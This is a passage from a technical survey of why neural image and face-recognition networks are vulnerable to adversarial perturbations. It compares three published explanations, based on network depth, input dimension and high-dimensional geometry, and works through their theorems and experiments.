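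Face networks scale the embedding to length one, so if the last layer's output h changes by a small amount Δh, the scaled embedding moves by at most about ‖Δh‖ / ‖h‖. Layers that double both the disturbance and the signal therefore leave the comparison score unchanged. The relevant quantity is the relative change in the output for a given relative change in the input, which *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) calls amplification. That paper derives how amplification grows with depth, but assumes that a disturbance has the same relative effect on the output whichever hidden layer it enters. In this model, extra layers matter because each introduces new errors. A perturbation of the image enters only once, so under the same assumption extra layers would not increase its relative effect.

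Linear classifiers, like the single-layer iris filters, are fragile even without depth. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* measured the average perturbation needed to make classifiers misread every digit in their training set. The root mean square perturbation per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers each. A stronger penalty on large weights raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.10. A very strong penalty raised it to 0.14, but also raised the error on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%. In this experiment, the size of the weights affected robustness more than the number of layers did.

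### When depth helps and when it hurts

The size of the weights is also central to the work of Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*. They asked how depth affects the average response to a random perturbation, and found that the answer depends on initialisation, the random choice of weights from which training starts. Their measure, called perturbation stability, is

P(f, ε) = average of ‖J(x)(x̂ − x)‖,

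where J(x) is the table of response rates used earlier for the input gradient, and x̂ is a random point within an l2 distance ε of the image x. The average runs over images, random points and initial weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less robust network.

The dependence on initialisation comes from a short calculation. Consider a hidden layer with m units, whose weights are random with mean zero and variance v. Before the rectifier, the layer multiplies the squared length of a disturbance by mv on average. The rectifier switches off about half of the units, which leaves mv/2. The typical stretch per layer is therefore

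γ = √(mv/2).

Engineers often use one of two variances. He initialisation sets v = 2/m, which gives γ = 1, so the disturbance keeps its length on average. LeCun initialisation sets v = 1/m, which gives γ ≈ 0.707, so each layer shrinks the disturbance by almost 30%. For both, Zhu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

P(f, ε)/ε ≤ ( √(L³m/d) × e<sup>−m/L³</sup> + √(o/d) ) × γ<sup>L−2</sup>,

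where o is the number of outputs. Under LeCun initialisation the last factor dominates in deep networks. At 20 layers it equals 1/512, and it halves with every two further layers, so depth makes the network more robust by this measure.

Under He initialisation the last factor is always 1, so depth affects the bound only through the first term. That term is negligible if the width is much larger than L³, but for a network of 50 layers L³ is 125,000, far more than the width of any ordinary layer. In that case the bound grows roughly as L<sup>1.5</sup>, so doubling the depth raises it about 2.8 times. If the variance is above 2/m, γ exceeds 1 and the bound grows exponentially, as in the 1.1 example.

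This result is stronger for LeCun initialisation, where the falling upper bound forces the average response down, than for He initialisation, where the rising bound only allows it to go up. The evidence that depth hurts under He initialisation comes from experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers on handwritten digits, and the average response rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. A 34-layer residual network also responded more strongly than an 18-layer one. An earlier theoretical bound grows about 2.8 times with every layer. The bound found by Zhu and colleagues grows more slowly, which refines the earlier result without contradicting it, because both are upper limits. In a related calculation by other researchers, the typical gradient does not depend on depth.

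The proof covers lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. For networks whose weights change substantially, Zhu and colleagues have a theorem only for two layers, which shows that greater width helps but cannot show the effect of depth. This gap matters because networks trained outside the lazy regime can also work well. In their test, a 110-layer residual network trained outside it classified 92.1% of small photographs correctly, against 92.9% for one trained within it.

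For face networks, LeCun initialisation may also help less than it seems to. At the start of training, each layer shrinks the signal and the disturbance by the same factor, and scaling the embedding to length one would cancel that factor. Batch normalisation, which residual networks commonly use, has a similar effect, because its output stays the same when all of a layer's weights are scaled by the same factor. The initial variance could still influence training, but it would not determine the stretch per layer as it does in the theorem.

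When a network has a single output, its response to random perturbations is a reasonable guide to its response to adversarial ones, because both grow in proportion to the length of the same gradient if the input dimension is fixed. But an embedding with 512 outputs can respond strongly in one direction and weakly in the rest, so two networks with the same average response to random noise could differ by a factor of up to √512, about 23, in their response to the worst perturbation.

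### Four face networks and a commercial matcher

Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on real face recognition systems in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, and argued that deep networks lose more accuracy under image distortions than older methods. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) is a longer version that adds a third database and more attacks.

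The four deep systems were OpenFace (an open version of FaceNet), VGG-Face, LightCNN and L-CSSE, which builds on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. The fifth was a commercial matcher that does not use deep learning. Goswami and colleagues took 4,688 frontal photographs of 293 people from the PaSC database and compared one half with the other. They also took 858 frontal photographs of 518 people from the MEDS database and compared each with all the others. They distorted a random half of the images in each database and measured the genuine accept rate at a false accept rate of 1%.

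One distortion drew thin black lines across the image, and three others blacked out the eyes, the forehead and brows, or the area a beard would cover. The fifth, which is closest to noise, flipped some of the three most significant bits of randomly chosen pixels. The table gives Goswami and colleagues' accept rates for this bit-flip noise, with the loss calculated in two ways.

| System | MEDS, clean → noisy (%) | Points lost | Share kept | PaSC, clean → noisy (%) | Points lost | Share kept |
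|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial matcher | 24.1 → 14.5 | 9.6 | 60% | 40.3 → 19.1 | 21.2 | 47% |
| OpenFace | 66.7 → 43.8 | 22.9 | 66% | 39.4 → 10.1 | 29.3 | 26% |
| VGG-Face | 78.4 → 45.0 | 33.4 | 57% | 54.3 → 1.3 | 53.0 | 2% |
| LightCNN | 89.3 → 71.5 | 17.8 | 80% | 60.1 → 29.5 | 30.6 | 49% |
| L-CSSE | 89.1 → 83.4 | 5.7 | 94% | 61.2 → 36.9 | 24.3 | 60% |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the deep network's recognition rate fell by more percentage points than the commercial matcher's, and Goswami and colleagues base their conclusion on this. But the matcher recognised only 24.1% of genuine pairs on the clean MEDS images, so it could lose at most 24.1 points there. VGG-Face lost more than that. Three of the four deep networks kept a larger share of their clean recognition rate than the matcher did on MEDS, and LightCNN and L-CSSE also did so on PaSC.

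Neither way of counting measures sensitivity alone, because the loss depends on how many genuine scores were already close to the threshold. Still, the conclusion that deep networks are more fragile should not depend on which one is used. The differences among the deep networks are also larger than any consistent difference between them and the matcher.

The VGG-Face row needs particular caution because the published figures conflict. Goswami and colleagues write in 2018 that the black lines lowered its rate by 28.1 points on PaSC, but their table gives a loss of 51.1 points on PaSC and 28.1 on MEDS. The main table of the 2019 version gives lower clean rates, 60.1% on MEDS and 31.2% on PaSC, while later tables in the same article keep the original figures. With the lower rates, VGG-Face would keep 75% of its clean rate under bit-flip noise on MEDS but still only 4% on PaSC. All four deep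 networks would then beat the matcher under that noise on MEDS.

The collapse on PaSC probably came from a stricter threshold as well as lower scores for genuine pairs. If half of the images stayed clean, about a quarter of the pairs contained no distorted image. At an unchanged threshold, those pairs alone would have given VGG-Face an accept rate of nearly 14%, or 8% with the lower baseline, but the measured rate was 1.3%. The network probably began to score distorted photographs of different people as similar. Holding false accepts at 1% would then have required a stricter threshold, which rejected clean pairs too.

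The other distortions were not especially harmful to deep networks either. When the eyes were covered, the matcher's accept rate fell to zero on both databases, while the deep networks' rates were between 6.5% and 39.1%. On PaSC, the beard-like mask cut the matcher's rate from 40.3% to 6.2%, while every deep network's rate stayed above 22%.

Bit-flip noise is also a large perturbation. According to the 2019 version, the noise flipped the top bit in 3% of pixels, the second in 5% and the third in 10%. These flips change a pixel's value by 128, 64 and 32 steps out of 255, respectively. The root mean square change over the whole image is about 28 steps, many times what the iterative attacks on ArcFace needed.

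Goswami and colleagues did test nearly invisible perturbations on VGG-Face, including some from DeepFool, a method that searches for the shortest path to a classifier's decision boundary. With DeepFool perturbations, the network's accept rate on MEDS was essentially unchanged (78.8%, compared with 78.4% without them), but its rate on PaSC fell from 54.3% to 28.6%. The network had the same number of layers in both tests, so depth cannot explain the difference. They attribute it to the lower image quality of PaSC. They computed the perturbations on general photographs and applied them to faces, so an attack aimed at each pair of face images might have done more damage.

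### What happened in the hidden layers

Goswami and colleagues also offered an explanation for this fragility, which is that each layer builds more complicated features from those of the previous layer, so noise that enters the early features carries through to the later ones. Their images of VGG-Face's internal responses show many filters reacting to the black lines or the mask more than to the face.

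They used this observation to build a detector. For each layer, it measures how far the response to a new image lies from the average response to 40,000 clean faces, and a simple classifier uses these distances to predict whether the image has been distorted. With VGG-Face's 20 layers, the detector correctly classified more than 99% of PaSC images and 84% to 87% of MEDS images, depending on the distortion. Goswami and colleagues attributed the weaker results with LightCNN to its smaller depth, which gives the detector only 13 distances. On MEDS, however, the LightCNN detector was more accurate than the VGG-Face detector for four of the five distortions.

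They then tried to repair the damage by switching off the filters that distortions affected most. On distorted MEDS images, this raised LightCNN's accept rate from 41.6% to 57.4%. Smoothing the images instead raised it to 52.5%, and doing both raised it to 61.3%, still well below the 89.3% on clean images. Some filters therefore account for much of the disturbance, which supports part of the explanation.

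Amplification by depth is a stronger claim because it requires the relative size of the disturbance to increase from one layer to the next. The detector does not measure that increase. It compares each image with an average face, so its distances mix the effect of the distortion with ordinary differences between people. A single well-chosen layer was also nearly as informative as all 20, with an average accuracy of 95.8% on PaSC. Noise would leave traces in the hidden layers even if the network passed it on without enlarging it.

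The comparison between VGG-Face and LightCNN seems to support the depth view better, since the deeper network kept a smaller share of its accept rate under bit-flip noise on both databases. But the two networks also differ in their activation functions and training data. VGG-Face was trained on photographs of 2,622 people, and LightCNN on photographs of nearly 100,000. VGG-Face did worst under noise on PaSC, but best in Grm and colleagues' noise test, which held the training data fixed. Researchers have since varied depth in more controlled tests of image classifiers. The commercial matcher cannot help settle the question for faces, because its internal design is unknown and it may differ from the networks in many ways besides not using deep learning.

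## The view that large inputs give networks large gradients

A rival explanation attributes the networks' vulnerability to the number of pixels instead of the number of layers. A larger image gives an attacker more values to change, and many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) proved that, for image classifiers before training, the harm from a perturbation of fixed visibility grows as the square root of the input dimension d, regardless of depth.

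### From a linear model to a square root

In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each of d input values by ε, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, moves the weighted sum by ε × m × d, where m is the average size of a weight. Because ε does not grow with the image, the harm should grow in proportion to d. They demonstrated this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. They argued that deep networks share the weakness because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, such as the rectifier, that make training easier.

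Growth in proportion to d requires m to stay the same as the image grows, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that it does not. The usual initialisations set the variance of the weights in inverse proportion to the number of inputs, to keep the signal steady from layer to layer. For a single unit connected to all d inputs, a variance of 1/d gives weights of typical size 1/√d. An ordinary image has no special relation to these random weights, so its contributions largely cancel. If pixel values have a typical size of 1, the output has a typical size of √d × 1/√d = 1. The contributions of an aligned perturbation all add up, and move the output by

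ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

The rule that keeps the signal steady therefore lets the effect of an aligned perturbation grow with image size. Weights of size 1/d would stop this growth, but the signal would fade from layer to layer and a deep network would not train.

### The first-order rise in loss

The same reasoning works for a whole network if its loss behaves almost linearly over the short distance that a perturbation covers. Write g for the input gradient of the loss. A small perturbation η then raises the loss by about

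g<sub>1</sub>η<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>η<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>d</sub>η<sub>d</sub>.

Under an l-infinity budget ε, the one-step attack is the best choice, and the rise is ε times the l1 norm ‖g‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute gradient values. Under an l2 budget ε<sub>2</sub>, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the rise is ε<sub>2</sub>‖g‖<sub>2</sub>. In both cases the rise equals the budget times the dual norm of the gradient, because the dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm and the l2 norm is its own dual.

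Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this approximation by training convolutional networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using several forms of adversarial training and gradient penalty. They used an iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 steps out of 255. The share of images whose classification the attack could change depended almost entirely on the average size of the gradient, regardless of the training method. The approximation was also fairly accurate on ArcFace, where Yang and colleagues' one-step attack needed a median budget only 18% to 29% larger than the iterative one.

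*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. A rectifier network is linear within each of many small regions of image space, and the paper shows that an image and its one-step adversarial version usually lie in different regions. The attack direction also crosses more region boundaries than a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but the first-order estimate requires only that the gradient change little between the two images. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that wide random networks of fixed depth meet this weaker condition. The gradient jumps at each boundary, but the jumps together remain small compared with the gradient.

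### Going from 112 to 224 pixels per side

A fair comparison between image sizes must keep the perturbation equally visible. If each of an image's d values changes by ε, the l2 length of the perturbation is ε√d. An l2 budget must therefore grow as √d to allow the same change per pixel. This scaling also preserves the ratio of the image's l2 length to the perturbation's.

The table shows what the law gives for a colour face crop at two sizes if each value changes by 8/255 and every gradient coordinate has a magnitude of exactly 1/√d.

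| Quantity | 112 × 112 | 224 × 224 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension d | 37,632 | 150,528 | × 4 |
| Size of each gradient coordinate | 0.0052 | 0.0026 | × ½ |
| l1 norm of the gradient | 194 | 388 | × 2 |
| l2 norm of the gradient | 1 | 1 | none |
| l2 budget | 6.1 | 12.2 | × 2 |
| First-order damage | 6.1 | 12.2 | × 2 |

Each coordinate of the gradient is half as large, but there are four times as many, so the first-order damage doubles. It also doubles in the l2 calculation, because the gradient's length stays the same while the permitted perturbation becomes twice as long. If the l2 budget were kept at 6.1 for both sizes, input dimension would appear to have no effect.

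The law also assumes that the attacker can change every value. If the attacker can change only k of the d values, the first-order damage under a per-value budget is about ε × k/√d, so an attack on a quarter of the crop does about a quarter as much damage as an attack on the whole crop. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies a general version of this restriction, in which perturbations must lie in a chosen subspace of the image space.

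A larger rise in loss does not necessarily change a decision, but other proofs connect the two for random networks. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that, when each layer is narrower than the one before, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation whose length is about 1/√d of the input's length. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to many other combinations of layer widths. Ignoring constant factors, the perturbation is about 0.5% of the input's length for the smaller crop and 0.26% for the larger one.

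The effect does not depend on the content of the images. Copying each pixel of a photograph into a block of four adds no information about the face, but the theorem still predicts the same doubling. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to the classifier, not the data.

### Why the number of layers drops out

In the proof, the gradient coordinate for one input value is a sum over every path from that input to the output. In a fully connected network, a path passes through one unit in each hidden layer and contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if a rectifier on the path is off. The weights have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so when the sum is squared and averaged, the products of two different paths average to zero, leaving only the squared contributions of individual paths.

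He initialisation gives a weight a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its unit, and the rectifier passes the signal half of the time. Each step therefore multiplies a path's average square by (2/n) × ½ = 1/n. With L layers of weights and hidden layers of width m, one path contributes 1/d × (1/m)<sup>L−1</sup>, and there are m<sup>L−1</sup> paths. The average squared gradient coordinate is

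m<sup>L−1</sup> × (1/d) × (1/m)<sup>L−1</sup> = 1/d.

With three hidden layers of 1,000 units, for example, there are a billion paths, each with a billionth of the influence. Adding a layer multiplies the number of paths and divides the influence of each by the same number, so the two effects cancel and only the input dimension remains as a factor.

The calculation assumes that each rectifier switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights, which is only approximately true. It also assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that weights of the same unit are uncorrelated, that all weights follow He initialisation, and that no path passes through a layer twice. The last assumption is symmetry, meaning that every input value reaches the output through the same mix of layer sizes. Fully connected networks satisfy it exactly, and convolutional networks nearly do, apart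 from the edges of the image. Without symmetry, the gradient's coordinates can differ in size, but its l2 norm still does not depend on d.

### Residual connections, pooling and training

The theorem does not cover residual networks such as ArcFace. Its proof requires random weights with mean zero, but a residual connection passes a block's input forward with a fixed weight of 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the principle to hold for residual networks too, but do not prove it.

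De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020) partly fill this gap in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*. They proved that, for infinitely wide random networks, including residual ones, the distance from an input to the nearest change of decision is at least about 1/√d of the input's norm, up to logarithmic factors. They also attacked 200 random residual networks at each of several image sizes, and the median distance scaled the same way. The guaranteed distance falls when a network makes the image much smaller before its final layer, by a factor of 16 if it reduces a 112 by 112 crop to a 7 by 7 map.

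Average pooling, which replaces a group of n neighbouring values with their mean, reduces the gradient. Its weights are fixed at 1/n, smaller than the typical 1/√n of a random layer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this shrinks the gradient by a factor of √n. If a network begins by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, the gradient halves, which exactly offsets the doubling caused by increasing the image's side from 112 to 224 pixels. Strided convolution, which shrinks the image by skipping positions, does not have this effect.

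They tested this by training 20 networks of each design on CIFAR-10. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, with almost the same accuracy, but the gain in robustness was smaller than predicted. After training, their gradients were about ten times as large as the theory implies, so training had undone part of the effect.

That result illustrates the law's main limitation, that its proof assumes random weights. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) extends a similar argument to networks during training, with perturbations of length proportional to 1/√d, but only if the weights stay close to their starting values. De Palma and colleagues compared random and trained residual networks, and found that training hardly changed the adversarial distance for images of handwritten digits but cut it to roughly a third for CIFAR-10 photographs. Simon-Gabriel and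 colleagues found √d growth in ordinarily trained networks when they enlarged the images, so the scaling can hold outside the assumptions behind it.

### How depth can cancel here and hurt elsewhere

Under He initialisation, Zhu and colleagues derived a bound that rises with depth, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found no effect of depth. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The table compares them with two others, leaving out constant factors.

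| Quantity under He initialisation | Effect of depth | Effect of input dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical gradient coordinate at one image | None | Falls as 1/√d | Simon-Gabriel and colleagues |
| Spread of the gradient coordinates | Can grow exponentially with L/width | None | Hanin |
| Steepest slope at any image, per-value budget | Grows as √ln(eL) in very wide networks | Grows as √d | Dirksen and colleagues |
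| Average response to random noise of fixed l2 length | Upper bound grows, unless the width far exceeds L³ | Upper bound falls as 1/√d | Zhu and colleagues |

The last row is consistent with the square-root law on input dimension, even though the response there falls as the input grows, because Zhu and colleagues keep the l2 length of the noise fixed. Keeping the change per pixel constant instead multiplies the response by √d, which cancels the fall. Replacing random noise with an aligned perturbation multiplies it by √d again, which gives the law of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

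The key result on depth comes from *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* (Hanin, 2018), which proves that in fully connected rectifier networks before training, the mean squared gradient coordinate is exactly 1/d at any depth and width. This also limits the quantity that Zhu and colleagues study. Averaged over random noise of l2 length up to ε, the typical response of a network with o outputs is at most about ε√(o/d), however many layers it has. Depth therefore cannot produce the growth that their bound allows before training. The growth must come from slack in the bound or from training, and their networks did respond more strongly with depth after training.

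Depth affects how unevenly the gradient is distributed. Hanin showed that the average fourth power of a gradient coordinate, which is large when a few values dominate, grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. For 50 layers of width 512, his lower bound is only 5% higher than for a very wide network. For 100 hidden layers of width 10, it is about 150 times as high. When the mean square is fixed, a large fourth power means that a few coordinates or a few random networks have very large gradients while the rest have small ones. The average absolute coordinate cannot exceed 1/√d, so in narrow networks depth may lower the average first-order damage but cannot raise it.

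An attacker who can choose the image as well as the perturbation cares about the network's steepest slope over all inputs. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) calculates this slope for wide random networks without biases. After conversion to the usual He initialisation, using a factor from *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, the slope for a perturbation limited separately at each input value grows as √d × √ln(eL), where d is the number of input values and L is the number of hidden layers. Going from 50 to 100 hidden layers raises the slope by 7%, while doubling the image's height and width doubles it.

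However, each layer must be extremely wide, with at least on the order of dL⁶ ln(eL) units, or about three quadrillion for a face crop and 50 layers. For networks with biases, the best upper bound grows roughly as √L, so the true effect of depth could be larger.

Bartlett and colleagues found that depth can even remove adversarial examples. When the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network computes a nearly constant function, so no small perturbation changes its decision, but such a network would also be useless for telling people apart.

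### From a loss to the angle between embeddings

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the law for a classifier's loss. Extending it to a face network's comparison score takes a further calculation, which is inferred from their result and does not appear in their paper.

Let h be the output of the last layer before scaling, with o numbers, and let θ be the angle between its direction and the stored embedding. Only the part of a change in h that is perpendicular to h turns the embedding. At He initialisation, each input value affects the relevant direction at a rate of about 1/√d, and scaling to length one divides this by ‖h‖. If pixel values have a typical size p, each number in h has a typical size of about p, by the same cancellation as before, so ‖h‖ is about p√o and does not depend on d. Adding up the absolute values over all d inputs gives

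largest first-order change in θ ≈ 0.8 × ε√d / (p√o), in radians.

The 0.8 is the ratio of the average absolute value to the root mean square for normally distributed gradient values. The square-root law therefore still holds, and the larger crop again doubles the effect of a given change per pixel.

Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes a classifier's loss and its gradient, but not the angle between two embeddings. The classification gradient also shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1. The angle's gradient does not shrink in this way, although the cosine score changes slowly when the two embeddings almost coincide.

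The formula allows a rough check on ArcFace. It predicts that an untrained network with 512 outputs and pixel values of typical size 0.5 would turn an embedding by about 3.7 degrees for a change of 1.2 steps out of 255, the median impersonation budget of Yang and colleagues' iterative attack. Reaching the ArcFace threshold takes 16.5 degrees if two people's embeddings start at right angles. The trained network thus appears about four times as sensitive as the formula predicts, or about twice as sensitive if the software scales pixels from −1 to 1. This estimate ignores residual connections and batch normalisation, but its direction agrees with the loss of robustness that De Palma and colleagues found after training on photographs.

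A doubled gradient halves the minimum perturbation only if the gap between the score and the threshold stays the same. A genuine pair with a cosine of 0.6, for example, is 20.4 degrees inside the ArcFace threshold. If a larger crop shows more facial detail, training may bring the two embeddings closer together. Raising the cosine to 0.84 at the same threshold would double the gap to about 40.8 degrees, so dodging would need the same change per pixel as before despite the doubled gradient.

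## The view that high-dimensional data make errors unavoidable

A rival view attributes the problem to the space in which images lie, whereas the previous two explanations attribute it to the network, through its layers or the gradients that come with a large input. With tens of thousands of dimensions, almost every point can be close to the edge of every large region, so any classifier would leave most images near a wrong answer. Changing the number of layers or improving the training could not remove such a limit. The theorems behind this view cover any classifier, including a biometric one, but the attack experiments used synthetic data and general image classifiers.

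### A plain example

If each of the 37,632 values in a colour face crop is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average brightness of the image will be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.0015. A cutoff at 0.5 divides all such noise images into a darker and a brighter half. An image one standard deviation above the cutoff crosses into the darker half if every value falls by about 0.0015, which is less than half of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

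This effect, called concentration of measure, does not depend on splitting the images by brightness. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a lower bound on how much of the cube of possible images lies near a region of any shape. If the region fills half of the cube, at least 99.4% of the cube lies within an l2 distance of 1 from it. Spread evenly over the face crop, that distance is 1.3 steps per value. The l2 distance between two random images is typically about 79.

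Similarly, two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly always about √2 times the radius apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) explains.

### From rare errors to nearby errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which sphere a point was on. The network made no errors on 20 million new points, but a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

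Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors have to be close by if they exist in any number. If a classifier gets a share q of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − q) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. In 37,632 dimensions, it is 0.012. Better accuracy raises the limit slowly: to double it, the error rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

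In this experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with one hidden layer, two hidden layers and eight layers. At the same error rate, all three designs had nearly the same average distance to the nearest error, close to the theoretical maximum. On this dataset, the extra layers did not make a network more fragile than expected from its error rate.

However, the theorem applies only if the network makes some errors. With unlimited data, the design with one hidden layer, which squares its inputs and so suits the task, learned a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples in the same 500 dimensions, so high dimension did not force it to make errors. After training on a million points, it again made no errors in random tests, but more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range needed for a perfect solution. Adversarial examples then existed, and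 high dimension made these rare errors easy to reach.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every distribution that shows concentration of measure. They show that if the error region has more than a negligible probability, expanding it slightly covers half of all inputs, and a second small expansion covers nearly all of them. For inputs made of n independent values, changing about √n of the values is enough, up to a constant factor. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find such changes in feasible computing time. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images are concentrated in this sense.

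Gilmer and colleagues found that the theory does not describe even simple real images well. For handwritten digits, they constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images but lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The digits vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere is the same in all directions, so their geometry permits a far more robust classifier than the one that training produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, also treats the geometric argument as a warning rather than a proof about real images.

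### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, came closer to photographs by assuming that a generator produces them. The generator turns a list of k normally distributed random numbers into an image. It is smooth, meaning that moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most s × t. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share that change class within an l2 distance η is at least

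1 − √(π/2) × e<sup>−η²/(2s²)</sup>.

This is 83% for η = 2s. If s = 1 and the images have the same typical length as the lists, about √k, such a change is 20% of an image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

In this model, the relevant dimension is k, the number of ways in which images can vary. Enlarging a photograph adds pixels but doesn't change k. Adding classes also makes errors easier to reach, but this effect grows slowly. Under the formula of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, the limit on the average perturbation falls by about 37% when the number of equally common classes rises from ten to a million.

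A limit of this kind has been compared with attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The limit guarantees that changes of 10% of an image's length as a vector can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. In the attacks, changes of about 0.02% were enough to fool two ordinary networks, and 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained one. These networks were therefore 50 to 500 times as fragile as the limit implies.

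A second measurement indicates that much of the measured fragility came from directions in which the images do not normally vary. When the attack could use only images that the generator could produce, it needed changes of 0.5% to 0.6% on the ordinary networks, more than 20 times as large as the unrestricted attack needed. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this gap is avoidable in principle. If a classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, an unrestricted attack needs a change at least half as large as a restricted one does.

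### A bound for the whole cube of images

Shafahi and colleagues do without a generator and treat an image as a point in a cube with one axis per input value. Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. The probability that the classifier gets it wrong, either immediately or after a change of l2 length at most ε, is at least

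1 − U<sub>c</sub> × e<sup>−πε²</sup> / (2πε).

Here U<sub>c</sub> is the density bound, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but its proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They also rewrite the bound using the mean squared change per value, γ = ε²/d:

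1 − U<sub>c</sub> × e<sup>−πdγ</sup> / (2π√(dγ)).

For the face crop, d = 37,632. With U<sub>c</sub> = 1, the bound gives these results:

| Mean squared change γ | Typical change per value | l2 length ε | Probability of an error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.6 steps of 255 | 1.94 | 0.9999994 |
| 0.000001 | 0.26 steps of 255 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

With a density bound of 1, a change of two or three steps per value seems to make an error almost certain, whatever the network. This bound means that the images of the class are pure noise, spread evenly over the whole cube, so a classifier that assigns the class at most half of the cube gets at least half of these images wrong before any attack. The simplified formula gives 0.27, below one half, only because it is loose for small changes. A tighter version from the same paper gives 0.69.

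The theorem is also much weaker when the perturbation is limited per value. Even for noise images and with the tighter version of the theorem, allowing each value to change by up to 8/255 raises the guaranteed error rate only from 50% to about 53%.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the number of pixels does not set the limit on robustness. They enlarged handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block, and proved that the best possible classifier for the large images withstands the same change per pixel as the best one for the small images. But ordinarily trained networks became less robust on the enlarged digits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root law would predict this, since it describes the gradients of particular networks rather than the best possible classifier.

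A second comparison kept the input dimension almost constant. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. Networks trained on the photographs were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads each class more widely through the cube.

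Unlike these classifiers, recognition systems can reject an image instead of assigning it to someone. Shafahi and colleagues point out that allowing a "don't know" answer can avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the named classes may then occupy very little of the cube, although an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. Dodging a biometric system would therefore remain easy, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that impersonation is possible.

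### Classes that fill almost none of the cube

The theorem depends on U<sub>c</sub> staying moderate as the number of dimensions grows. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, studied what happens when it does not. They scaled the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and considered a classifier that withstands all changes up to an l2 length ε, except on a share δ of the images. If such a classifier exists, at least one class must have all but a share δ of its images in a region with a volume of at most

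C × e<sup>−dε</sup>,

where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. A robust classifier is therefore possible only if some class occupies an exponentially small part of the space.

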